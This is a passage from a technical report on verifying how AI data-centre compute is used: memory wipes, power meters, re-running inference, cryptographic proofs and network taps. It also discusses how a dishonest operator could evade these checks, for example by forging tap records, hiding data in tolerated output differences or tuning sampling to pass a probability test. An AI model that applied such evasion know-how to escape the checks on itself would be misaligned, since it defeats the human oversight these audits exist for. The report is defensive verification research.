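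The bound falls to 0.059, its lowest value, only if the auditor can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the agreement restricts the operator in other ways. That would still leave room for the equivalent of 11,800 GPUs at the reference site (own calculation), so the meter alone cannot support an assurance of 1%. The researchers calibrated the method with one GPU's internal energy counter, so an external meter on many servers could have further errors.

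### Memory challenges and wipes

A secret training run has to store its progress, so it would have to start again if the auditor could make the operator erase every place where that progress might be. The operator could fake the result of a simple erasure command. In a proof of secure erasure, the operator has to fill the memory with unpredictable data, and the auditor then asks for the contents of random locations. If the operator had kept something else in part of the memory, it could not answer every request in time.

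samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post on Amodo's blog, describes the firm's first test. Sending enough random data for a whole rack, about 500 terabytes, over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo instead sends a short seed, from which the machine computes the data through a long chain of hashes. A cheater that threw away part of the data would have to recompute many hashes to answer a challenge. Amodo assumes an answer takes at most a millisecond to arrive. The server's main processor can compute 40,900 hashes in that time, but recomputing a discarded value takes at least 65,536.

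The method requires computing many more hashes than fit in memory, so filling 130 gigabytes as one large structure would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces cuts this time sharply. Amodo estimates from measurements on an H200 server that wiping a GB200 compute tray without its disks would take 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 terabytes of disks would raise this to around 24 hours, based on a one-terabyte drive that took 95 minutes to fill. Amodo has not timed a complete wipe of a GB200. Its working demonstration, on a small hobby computer called a Raspberry Pi, erased an attached drive and more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory.

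Even a successful wipe would leave some memory untouched, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to perform the wipe. Amodo expects to get the untouched memory below one gigabyte in total. That is too little for a large model, but if every four-GPU tray of a 200,000-GPU site kept one gigabyte, the site would keep about 50 terabytes, enough for fifty one-terabyte models (own calculation). The operator would have to split a model across the trays and reassemble it later, and backend taps might record those transfers. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has yet to work out how to wipe it.

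The operator could also move a secret model from one machine to another during the wipe. A timeout of one millisecond can't prevent this, because data can cross a fast network in microseconds. The auditor therefore has to disconnect the machines or wipe all of them at once.

A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of a tray's working time if it lasted 43 minutes and 14% if it lasted 24 hours. Removing the local disks may therefore be cheaper than wiping them. With weekly wipes, a secret training run inside one Vera Rubin rack could reach only about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations before losing its progress, compared with 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year without wipes (own calculations). Wipes would also make bandwidth caps more effective, because restoring a saved model would be slow.

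A successful wipe shows that little earlier data survived, but not what the chips had been doing. A memory challenge during normal work can give some evidence of how the chips are being used. The auditor asks for random parts of the model that a GPU supposedly holds, and a quick, correct answer shows that the model is in the GPU's memory or very close by. If declared data fill nearly all the memory, little room remains for a secret job.

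### Precision against trust

Supporters of on-chip evidence argue, with good reason, that it is more precise than power measurements. A certificate can identify the code, data and model, while a power sensor cannot reliably show how much work a GPU did. Once the right circuits are in the chip, collecting this evidence also requires no cables, clamps or separate monitors. Baker and colleagues accept that on-chip evidence could eventually leave the smallest margins of error.

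The critics object mainly that it would take too long and require too much trust. Fixing a weakness in the circuits means designing a new chip and replacing the old ones. In November 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* still said that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". Even then, both states would have to trust the finished chips. The same problem led Cankaya and colleagues to design their gateway around optical splitters.

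Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect violations without the others. If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time (own calculation).

The layers are less independent in practice. Analogue sensors and network taps both rely on re-running the declared work to confirm that it happened, so a trick that fooled the re-running could weaken both. An operator that learned in advance which machines inspectors would visit could also defeat several layers at once.

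The choice depends on who is auditing whom. A government that trusts the chip's manufacturer can use telemetry and attestation to supervise cloud customers within its own borders, at little running cost. For an agreement between rivals about chips already in use, external sensors and memory wipes are the better starting point, because each side can supply its own equipment and neither has to trust data from the other's chips.

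## Re-running the sampled work

A recorded hash or power reading supports an operator's declaration only if someone reruns the declared job and gets the same result. But GPUs often give slightly different results when they repeat a job, so the auditor must either tolerate small differences or find a way to reproduce them. This choice affects how much an operator can hide, and it can cost more than the checks.

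### Why the same prompt gives different answers

AI chips store numbers with few digits and round after most additions, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits each long sum into pieces, and its software chooses the split partly based on how much data the GPU is processing at once.

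That amount varies because a server handles many users' requests together, in a batch that grows when the server is busy. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the AI company Thinking Machines identified changing batch sizes as the main reason AI services give inconsistent answers. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different answers, although the software always picked the most likely token.

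*MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size changed the next token 0.32% to 0.59% of the time for two Llama models. If these changes are independent, a 600-token answer has an 85% to 97% chance of containing at least one (own calculation). After the first change, the rest of the answer may also differ. Even one changed token means the new answer's hash won't match the recorded one, and the auditor can't tell from the hashes whether one token differs or all of them.

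The auditor can keep the two runs from diverging by feeding the recorded answer into the model and checking which token it would have chosen next at each position. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the GPU can process all the positions at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. Small differences between the runs still remain.

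### Accepting a close match

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the model's intermediate values, instead of hashes. Every 32 tokens, the operator's server saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes them as a polynomial in 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space that all the layer's activations would need. The auditor later runs the declared model on the recorded text and compares the two sets of values. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

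Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The thresholds separated honest runs from altered ones perfectly, but Ong and colleagues chose them after analysing these same errors, so the result needs confirming on new data. They also found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight retraining to be even harder to detect.

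The method also can't show that the declared model wrote the text. An operator could write an answer with a smaller model, or compose one that contains a hidden message, and then run the declared model on it to get valid activations.

DiFR closes much of this gap by also checking the random choice of each token. Like Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' test, it requires the auditor to know the random seed. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for every possible token, adds it to the model's score for that token and picks the token with the highest total. In the experiments, more than 98% of the recomputed tokens matched the recorded ones. Where they differ, the auditor measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total and averages these differences over many tokens.

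Karvonen and colleagues tested three models and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly identify a model compressed to 4 bits. They also tried a simpler test that measured only how probable the text was. An operator could evade that test by adjusting the sampling randomness, but this didn't work against DiFR.

The method was less sensitive when the auditor had to accept honest results from several kinds of hardware. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an auditor who allowed for the differences between A100 and H200 GPUs missed a small increase in the randomness setting and a simulated bug that chose between the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. The method detected both when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the operator.

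A dishonest operator can hide information in any difference the auditor tolerates between the original output and the re-run. Rinberg and colleagues' method left less than 0.5% of an answer's capacity for hidden information. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that re-running would have to push this below 0.01%, a limit 50 times stricter, to slow training substantially without frequent memory wipes or proof that nearly all the computing is accounted for. Its author knew of no prototype that had reached the threshold for any of these three measures.

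### Reproducing every bit

The differences between runs may look random, but most of them are predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA GPUs with two common software packages and no special settings. The results were identical down to the last bit when these five details stayed the same:

- the GPU model
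- the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
- the way the work is divided among GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change while a service is running, so the operator can record them once. Recording the batch size takes one number per forward pass. Servers that process prompts and generate answers in the same pass also have to record each request's stage and text length. The auditor also needs the sampling seed and settings.

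The other requests in a batch affected the result only through their number, not their contents. An auditor could therefore fill the other places with dummy text and check one customer's answer without reading anyone else's.

Some models compressed to whole-number weights gave unpredictable results because their software added partial sums in whatever order they finished. For one model, Cankaya traced the problem to a few lines of code and avoided it by switching to another routine.

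The auditor doesn't need the operator's type of GPU. Cankaya built a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In a test on part of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The program doesn't yet handle chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. It also lacks some proprietary routines that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs occasionally use for short texts.

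With exact matching, rounding may also reveal the true batch size if an operator adds secret requests to a batch and declares the smaller size. This isn't reliable, because neighbouring sizes such as four and five sometimes give identical results. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt.

### Forcing consistency or logging more

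Some developers instead change their software so that the batch size never affects the result. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the routines it wrote for its V4 models. For Thinking Machines' version, Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20%. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives a Thinking Machines result in which a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the consistent routines, a 38% loss of throughput. The 20% figure may describe single operations and the 38% a complete task.

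At the reference site, a 20% loss would waste the work of 40,000 GPUs, or $1.9 billion of the site's cost (own calculation). Thinking Machines' code was an early demonstration, so DeepSeek's experience may be a better guide to what a large company could achieve. Other designs make only part of the traffic consistent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, whose overhead grows roughly with the share of requests that need exact results. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of every batch fixed, whatever requests are in it.

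Logging the batch size avoids the slowdown altogether. It also preserves the evidence of secret requests, which consistent routines erase.

Other small additions to the log reduce the amount of text that the auditor has to re-run. Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, saves a compressed fingerprint of the activations and needs no seed. The table combines their results with Cankaya's:

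| What the operator logs | Extra data | Tokens needed to detect 4-bit weights | Tokens needed to detect an 8-bit KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | One number per request | About 300 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Activation fingerprints | 0.4 to 30 bytes per token | 2 to 4 | 4 to 20 |
| The five details and a hash of one late activation | One number per forward pass and 32 bytes per hash | One text | One text |

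The size of the fingerprints depends most on which GPU models the operator and auditor use. When both used H200s, 0.4 bytes per token were enough to detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly. When the operator used A100s and the auditor H200s, it took 30 bytes. For the reference site's text traffic, this amounts to 10 and 780 terabytes a day, respectively (own calculation). An auditor who has the same type of GPU as the operator, or can imitate it, saves far more than the price of a few machines.

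### What a checking budget buys

Suppose the auditor gets a checking cluster with 1% of the site's computing power, or 2,000 GPUs at the reference site. If checking is ten times less efficient than the original work, perhaps because the cluster has to imitate another chip's rounding, the cluster can re-run one computation in 1,000. The operator could then expect to run about 1,000 bad computations before the auditor caught one, and would have a 5% chance of running 3,000 without being caught.

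Whether 1,000 bad computations matter depends on their size. A typical request has 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer, according to usage data that Cankaya cites. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations for this, so one H100 could process 1,000 such requests in about an hour. If a "computation" were a day's work by a pod, 1,000 of them would take the whole site more than a day and could add up to 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations (own calculations). The agreement therefore has to limit how much the operator can declare as one computation.

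An auditor who only wants to put an upper limit on the share of bad work needs a much smaller cluster. Checking 10,000 typical requests a day, enough to rule out a bad share above 0.03%, would take about four H100s even at a tenth of normal efficiency (own calculation). The other 1,996 GPUs would be useful only for detecting violations too rare to describe well as a percentage.

Ordinary processors might also be enough. Cankaya estimates that three high-end ones could re-run 3,200 typical requests a day, but that about 30 would be needed if imitating the GPU's rounding made the work ten times slower. The highest estimate, for 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, is 275 processors without that slowdown. This seems to be for processors running at full speed. At the 60% Cankaya assumes elsewhere, about 460 would be needed, or 4,600 with the slowdown (own calculation).

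The lower estimate has a more serious problem. Its 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches of 64, so they aren't independent samples. If an operator put all its false records into 0.1% of the batches, checking 50 batches would have a 5% chance of finding one, instead of the stated 96%. To reach 96%, the auditor would need to check one request from each of 3,200 different batches. Re-running those batches in full would take 64 times as much computing, or roughly 1,800 processors (own calculations). Using dummy text for the other requests in each batch wouldn't reduce the work unless the emulator could skip them. The processors would still cost little compared with a $9.3 billion site.

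### Whose computers do the checking

If the checking cluster consists of the auditor's own trusted machines, the auditor can inspect the program and the model, but no method can correctly classify every possible program as training or inference. It would be easier for the two sides to approve a list of inference programs and models in advance. The machines would then only have to confirm that the operator used a program and model from the list.

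The operator worries that these machines might leak the data they process. If physical isolation limited the leak to 1 kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-megabyte file explaining a new training method would take just over two hours (own calculations). Isolation therefore protects weights much better than it protects ideas or customers' messages.

Cankaya's checking facility is meant to address both sides' concerns. Each side supplies a computer, and the two computers release a verdict only if they agree on it. The auditor's challenges enter through a one-way optical link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other. The operator can watch the link through splitters. The machines inside must be programmable because the rules and tests will change, but this makes them easier to attack than a network tap. Cankaya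 would replace the facility with zero-knowledge proofs if these became practical.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes a protocol that assumes at least one of two servers is honest. That assumption suits a facility where each side trusts its own computer. It would fail if one side corrupted the other's machine as well as its own.

If the operator supplies all the checking machines, the auditor learns no secrets but can't be sure what program the machines are running. The auditor can still compare hashes of the inputs and outputs with the network records, and limit the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computing used.

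### Separating training from inference by size

Those limits may be enough to rule out a large training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes that the operator show that its work divides into small, separate pieces. Each output must follow from fixed weights and code, a small input and a limited amount of computing. An answer to a user fits this description, since the server can delete the conversation afterwards and still answer the next user.

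Training doesn't fit within the limits because each step builds on the previous ones. To repeat one training step of a trillion-parameter model, the checking machine needs the current weights and the optimizer's running averages. These take up 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times as much as a million-token prompt (about 2 megabytes). The operator could try starting from the original weights and repeating all the training so far, but the computing and the training data would then exceed the limits.

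Compression narrows this gap, but an update compressed as much as Covenant-72B's would still be about 27 gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model, more than 13,000 times the size of the prompt. Random checks should also catch such updates quickly. If each of 2,800 racks sent one, and the auditor re-ran one transfer in 1,000, the auditor would have a 94% chance of catching the operator at the first exchange (own calculations).

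Reuter and colleagues argue that even training algorithms designed to evade the test could not complete a frontier run. The size gap makes this plausible for training from scratch. Light modification of an existing model is harder to rule out, because LoRA weights may take up only a few megabytes. The test also misses reinforcement learning if the operator computes the updates at a hidden site. If a data centre passed the test, that would be good evidence that it was not hosting a frontier pretraining run, but much weaker evidence that nobody was using its output to improve a model.

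As with bandwidth caps, honest work such as long videos and agents that remember past sessions needs looser limits, which leave more room for training.

### Proofs instead of re-running

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that a particular hidden model produced an output without revealing the model. The auditor can check the proof on any computer, so the two sides don't need a shared facility. The operator does most of the extra computing, because producing a proof takes far more computing than the original work.

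Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues list 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also give about 15 minutes as the proving time.

One GPU takes 803 seconds per proof, so it can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs can produce about 10,800. If all of those proofs succeed, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of that day's work was bad. The 100 GPUs are 0.05% of the reference site. Each proof might take eight times as long for a model that used 100 billion parameters per token, which would raise the bound to about 0.2% (own calculations).

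The bound still allows a lot of text to escape. The reference site produces about 26 trillion tokens a day, and 0.028% of that is 7 billion tokens, or 14 gigabytes at two bytes per token. If bad steps could also send false KV-cache entries out of the monitored area, at 70 kilobytes per token, the daily total would rise to about 500 terabytes (own calculations). Proofs on this scale work better alongside a limit on outgoing traffic.

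Long conversations could make the proofs take far more computation. Each new token depends on everything before it, so a proof that starts from the raw prompt has to cover the computation for the whole text. In the worst case, 10,000 tokens of context would multiply the work by 10,000, and the 100 GPUs would produce about one proof a day.

The operator might avoid this by committing to the KV cache after every token. The auditor would pick one step, and the proof would only have to show that the committed cache and the latest token led to the next token and the new cache entries. An earlier false step would have its own chance of being picked. However, the proof would still have to cover the model's use of the cache, which is about 700 megabytes for 10,000 tokens.

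*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured how proving time grows with context length for two small GPT-2 models. Proofs for 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proofs for 4 tokens. This suggests that fixed overhead accounts for most of the proving time for short texts, but 32 tokens is too few to predict the proving time for 10,000.

These systems also don't prove exactly what the GPU did. Most work with whole numbers, so the operator first has to convert the model, which can slightly change its answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies proofs to randomly chosen parts of models with up to 70 billion parameters, acknowledges that proving such a replay is not evidence that the original run took place. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists exact agreement across hardware as an open problem. Proofs therefore don't remove the need for the repeatability that re-running requires.

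*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The operator commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only a few entries that the auditor picks. The method relies on different models producing different intermediate values, so its protection is weakest when the differences are small.

### Why training is harder to check

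An auditor can re-run a single answer out of billions, but re-running a training step means repeating the combined work of thousands of GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the training of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If it took 100,000 steps, each step needed about 300,000 times as much computing as the typical request. Repeating one step would take a single H100 about 13 days (own calculations). The operator would also have to save the model's state before every step the auditor might choose.

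Training is also harder to make repeatable. Cankaya tested only inference and notes that the backward pass can use additions whose order varies from run to run. Developers can replace these additions, and DeepSeek already does to make training more stable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. But when several GPUs shared the work of a single layer, computing large sums in a fixed order reduced the bandwidth between them by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose new software for this case.

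Existing proofs cover only small parts of training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 554 seconds to prepare the commitments and 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step for a 13-billion-parameter model, and used 3.9 terabytes of memory. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 53 seconds for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but it certifies the outcome of training instead of every step.

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the operator's GPUs repeat a step, and the proof system checks randomly chosen entries of the results against hashes saved during training, instead of proving the whole computation. To check one entry of a matrix product, it needs only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. They estimate that the changes to training would add 2% to 10% to its cost, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, not counting the proofs. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that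 proving training with conventional methods would take about 500,000 times the original computing. The 2% to 10% estimate is for a system that nobody has built, and it leaves out most of the proving work included in the earlier estimate.

Even a perfect re-run can't rule out a false description. An operator could declare a "training program" that simply copies finished weights out of its training data, and it would give the same result every time. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to have the structure of gradient descent, and using records of total computing to limit how much the operator could use to invent a false history. For inference, they suggest requiring every widely used model to have a declared training history. An auditor who begins with inference, where checks take fewer resources, still has to find out where each approved model came from.

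## Moving evidence collection to lower levels over time

An agreement could take effect years before all of its monitoring equipment is ready. Cankaya proposes that auditors first tap the edge of each data centre, then tap the storage network, and finally take samples from the compute network. Edge taps could go in almost immediately, because even a worldwide programme would need few of them. Storage taps would follow over about a year, or within months if governments were in a hurry. Manufacturers would need several years to make enough parts for the compute network, though Cankaya thinks an urgent effort could shorten that time too.

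The edge comes first because of its price, but storage comes before compute traffic because it is easier to collect and use as evidence. Cankaya estimates that sampling compute traffic on the links between pods would cost about 0.2% of a site's price, less than storage taps. But storage taps use ordinary receivers and hashing chips, and a hash is enough to identify a file. To use compute traffic, the auditor needs scarce optical selectors, labels from the operator's software and a reliable way to match captured numbers to a re-run.

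The auditor can honestly certify more at each stage:

| Evidence in place | Cankaya's timing | What the auditor can certify | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | Immediately | The checked answers came from declared models, and unexplained output stayed below a stated rate | Secret work whose results stay inside |
| Storage taps as well | Months to a year | Servers loaded no undeclared model from shared storage and saved no undeclared checkpoint there | Extra work by a declared model, or training kept in memory |
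| Samples of traffic between pods as well | Several years | No large undeclared training run exchanged gradients between pods | Work inside one pod |
| Taps on copper links as well | At least a year before manufacturing starts | No large undeclared job ran across the GPUs of a rack | Work on a single GPU |

All four claims are subject to the method's sampling limits and depend on inspectors having found every cable. They also cover only the period since installation. A storage tap that starts working in 2028 can't show what the site trained in 2027, and a forbidden model might still be in a server's memory or on a local drive. The auditor therefore needs an inventory of stored files at the start, and ideally a memory wipe.

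### Inference sites first

Cankaya recommends an inference-only site for the first demonstration. The answers such a site produces have to leave it, so taps at its edge record what the operator declares. The result of a training run can stay inside the building, where those taps would miss it. Re-running one answer also takes far less computing than repeating a training step.

Simple equipment can also cover part of the gap until backend taps are ready. Inference needs little traffic between groups of chips, so a bandwidth cap can hold back ordinary training without blocking inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install software monitors and limits in a couple of person-weeks. They suggest that companies adopt these voluntarily at first and regulators require them later. An audit between rivals would need sealed hardware instead of software.

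The certificate for such a site should rule out "large pretraining runs" rather than "training", because reinforcement learning and light modification of an existing model need much less communication and might fit under the cap.

Starting with inference also leaves a gap between sites. If an operator has two sites of equal size and declares one for inference, the auditor can say much more about the chips there than about the other half. The operator would naturally put a secret training run at the other site. The operator would also lose some flexibility, since it could no longer use spare inference capacity for experiments at night. These are good reasons to treat inference sites as a first stage and to set a date for the second stage.

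### Enough parts for the world's chips

Cankaya's estimate of the parts needed worldwide is inconsistent. It starts from a stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents, or 58,600 reference pods, but its totals correspond to 390,600 pods, or the 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects in 2027. The table gives totals for both stocks, with those for 15 million recalculated from the same parts list.

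| Part | For 15 million H100-equivalents | For 100 million | Production figures that Cankaya cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical selectors | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 optical switches in 2023, over 50,000 forecast for 2029 |
| Transceivers for the compute network | 30 million | 200 million | About 71 million of the two fastest types forecast for 2026 |
| Transceivers for the storage network | 7.5 million | 50 million | The same |
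| Hashing chips for storage taps | 176,000–352,000 | 1.2–2.3 million | Perhaps a few million a year |
| Splitters for both networks | 19 million | 125 million | About 201 million over 2025–27 for China Mobile alone |

At the output forecast for 2029, the smaller fleet would need 14 months of the world's production of optical switches, and the larger one almost eight years. At the 2026 supply rate, the transceivers for the compute network would take five months for the smaller fleet and almost three years for the larger one (own calculations). Getting the parts would take longer in practice, because other customers have already ordered most of them.

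The figures may overstate the problem. A new chip that does the work of several H100s counts as several chips in this measure, but Cankaya notes that link speeds are growing more slowly than computing power. Counting physical chips avoids this. The 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report would fill about 79,000 pods and need 40 million transceivers for the compute network (own calculation). A selector with one output is probably also easier to make than the large switches in the market figures. Cankaya thinks production of optical switches depends mainly on demand, and cites a market forecast that rose by about 40% within a year.

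The storage taps look harder to supply than the proposed timing suggests. Equipping the larger fleet could use up a year's output of suitable hashing chips, so a rollout within months is plausible only for a fleet about the size of the smaller one. Custom chips would solve the supply problem at high volume, but someone would have to design them first.

Inference-only sites would reduce the demand for selectors. If sealed hardware capped the traffic between pods at those sites, the auditor would not need selectors there and could keep them for training sites.

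### What engineers have built

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list two prototypes that use physical network taps, one by Ulyssean in 2025 and one by Amodo in 2026. Amodo is also building the pilot that combines taps with re-running on a rack of H200 GPUs.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* measured whether available equipment can hash the data on a 400-gigabit link as it arrives. A server with a 32-core processor kept up using either of two fast algorithms when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long, but no algorithm kept up with 64-byte packets. Amodo also tested NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, but the card's hashing hardware reached only 162 gigabits a second because the data had to cross the card's memory twice. Amodo has left FPGAs, on which Cankaya's price estimates depend, for later work. It considers links of 1.6 terabits a second difficult for now because suitable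 hardware is scarce.

These results fit the proposed order. A handful of such servers could probably hash the text traffic at the edge of the 200,000-GPU reference site, even allowing for its small packets. Storage taps would need about eight servers per pod, or some 6,000 for the site. Hashing everything a pod can send to other pods would take 256 servers, eight times the number that house its GPUs (own calculations). Smaller, cheaper hardware is therefore essential for collecting evidence further inside the site, though not at the edge.

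The two fast algorithms also have a drawback for audits between rivals, because both use a secret key. If only the auditor has the key, the operator can't recompute the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else, and that check is central to Cankaya's design. BLAKE3 needs no key, but it kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. AI data centres often use packets of that size internally, but text answers at the edge travel in much smaller ones.

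In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people planned demonstrations. They found programmable network cards easier to experiment with and FPGAs more secure. Amodo's measurements weaken the case for the cards at 400 gigabits per second. Cankaya also reports that the field is short of people and money.

Amodo grades the field's progress in a status report, the Verification SITREP. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the algorithms have advanced well, but most of the work of turning them into a deployed system has not. Amodo rates four areas as not on track: the security of the re-running servers, reporting, proof that taps are correctly placed, and physical security and audits. Attempts to defeat the re-running had not started.

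Lucid Computing wants to change some of those grades within 18 months. Its first test uses two servers with 16 H100s in total and covers claims about where the machines are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. A government-funded institute will attack the system with false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering, using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power draw with an error of at most 10%.

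The testbed will provide limited evidence about Cankaya's first stage, which relies partly on secure hardware inside the chips and records measurements of network traffic instead of the contents. Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 GPUs, and that the hardest parts are handling the number of devices and proving correct installation.

### Plan A and its critics

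AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the governments first trace the existing chips, then move them to audited sites, and then monitor them with technology that is one to two years away.

Tracing has to come first because a tap provides no information about chips in another building. The move would also be a cheap time to install fibre that can take a splitter. On Cankaya's timetable, two years would be enough for edge and storage taps but probably not for taps on compute traffic. The two timetables agree, but this is weak evidence because Plan A's verification plan links to Cankaya's work and so may not be independent of it.

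*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an attempt to follow the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement raises a more specific objection. The commenter expects that researchers who can still share ideas freely will find a learning algorithm so efficient that it makes AI dangerous on modest hardware, which would make rules for giant data centres of little use. Another commenter replies that Plan A does include significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another proposal in the discussion, "Plan A*", relies mainly on restricting the supply of chips. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

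The choice between these plans affects how soon an auditor has to look inside racks. One Vera Rubin rack can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year, roughly an eighth of 10<sup>26</sup>. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Parshall estimates for today, then in less than two years a rack running for a year could match a present-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the 50% a year that Parshall assumes under a treaty, reaching that point would take about five years (own calculations). Plan A would therefore give engineers more time to develop copper taps, but it would need more parts because its stock of chips keeps growing. Plan A* would need fewer parts but might need the finer ones sooner.

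### Copper, encryption and the next level down

Some trends are making deeper taps easier. The industry is moving to single-mode fibre, and large orders would justify custom hashing chips. Investors are also funding optics that could replace copper. The startup Lumilens launched in August 2026 with $900 million in backing, according to Data Center Richness' *5 Notable Data Center Links, Aug 8 2026*. Its chips can put optical links in a GPU's package or, as a likely interim step, on the same circuit board as the GPU.

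Other trends hide more traffic. Cankaya expects the growth of copper racks to make edge and storage taps more important. NVIDIA is also encrypting more of its internal links, so even a new optical link may carry data that the auditor can't read.

After the links between pods, the next place to collect evidence may be a switch chip rather than another fibre. The chips that switch a Vera Rubin rack's GPU links sit in just nine trays, while the rack has thousands of copper cables. But if the GPUs encrypt data before sending it, the switch handles only encrypted data, and the auditor would need evidence from the GPU itself, or from its power cable and memory.

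These options have different lead times. An auditor can clamp a current sensor around a cable in an existing server. Copper taps require a switch or retimer manufacturer to cooperate and at least a year of development. A change to the GPU would probably take more than two years, so it is unlikely to reach data centres before 2029. If algorithms keep improving at today's pace, governments would have to order development of copper taps within the next few months to have them before a single rack can match today's largest runs.

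### Choices that are hard to reverse

Some early decisions add little cost but determine what auditors can do later. For example, Cankaya's design separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, so the two sides could later change the checking method without changing the taps.

Better software can't recover details that nobody recorded, so operators should log the details needed for an exact re-run, such as batch sizes and software versions, from the first day, even if auditors accept approximate matches for now. They should also keep the keys to any encrypted traffic.

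Amodo rejects 64-bit hashes because accidental matches would be too common. On a full 400-gigabit link carrying the smallest packets, the first accidental match would occur after about nine seconds on average with 64 bits, and after over a thousand years with 128. But an operator that can compute the hashes itself could search for two different files with the same 128-bit hash, which takes around 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> attempts. A thousand GPUs trying ten billion hashes a second each would need about three weeks (own calculations). A log that has to remain reliable for years should therefore use 256 bits, as Cankaya's does.

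Optics are the most urgent purchase decision, because every new data centre that opens without single-mode fibre adds to the number of transceivers a later retrofit would need. When Cankaya counted 15 million H100-equivalents, operators had yet to install 85% of the stock expected in 2027. If all of that remaining stock came with single-mode fibre, retrofitting the compute network would take 30 million transceivers instead of 200 million (own calculation).

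The agreement must also say how long operators keep the original data. Cankaya thinks operators could technically keep inference traffic, training data and some checkpoints indefinitely. One year would be too short for many improvements. If engineers spent 18 months building and attacking a new test, the operator would already have deleted everything from before the work began. At the disk prices used for the edge, storing five years of text from the reference site would cost about €7.5 million as bare tokens and prompts, or €210 million with all the packaging (own calculation). It is therefore worth making the packaging reproducible before the archive grows.

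### When to move inward

Amodo describes progress in verification as a ladder with two dimensions, robustness and precision. If a test team forges the records of an edge tap, the problem is robustness, and the auditor should repair the tap before adding finer ones, because those might use the same hashing chip and fail in the same way. Collection should move inward when the problem is precision, meaning that the existing equipment works but still leaves too much room for secret work.

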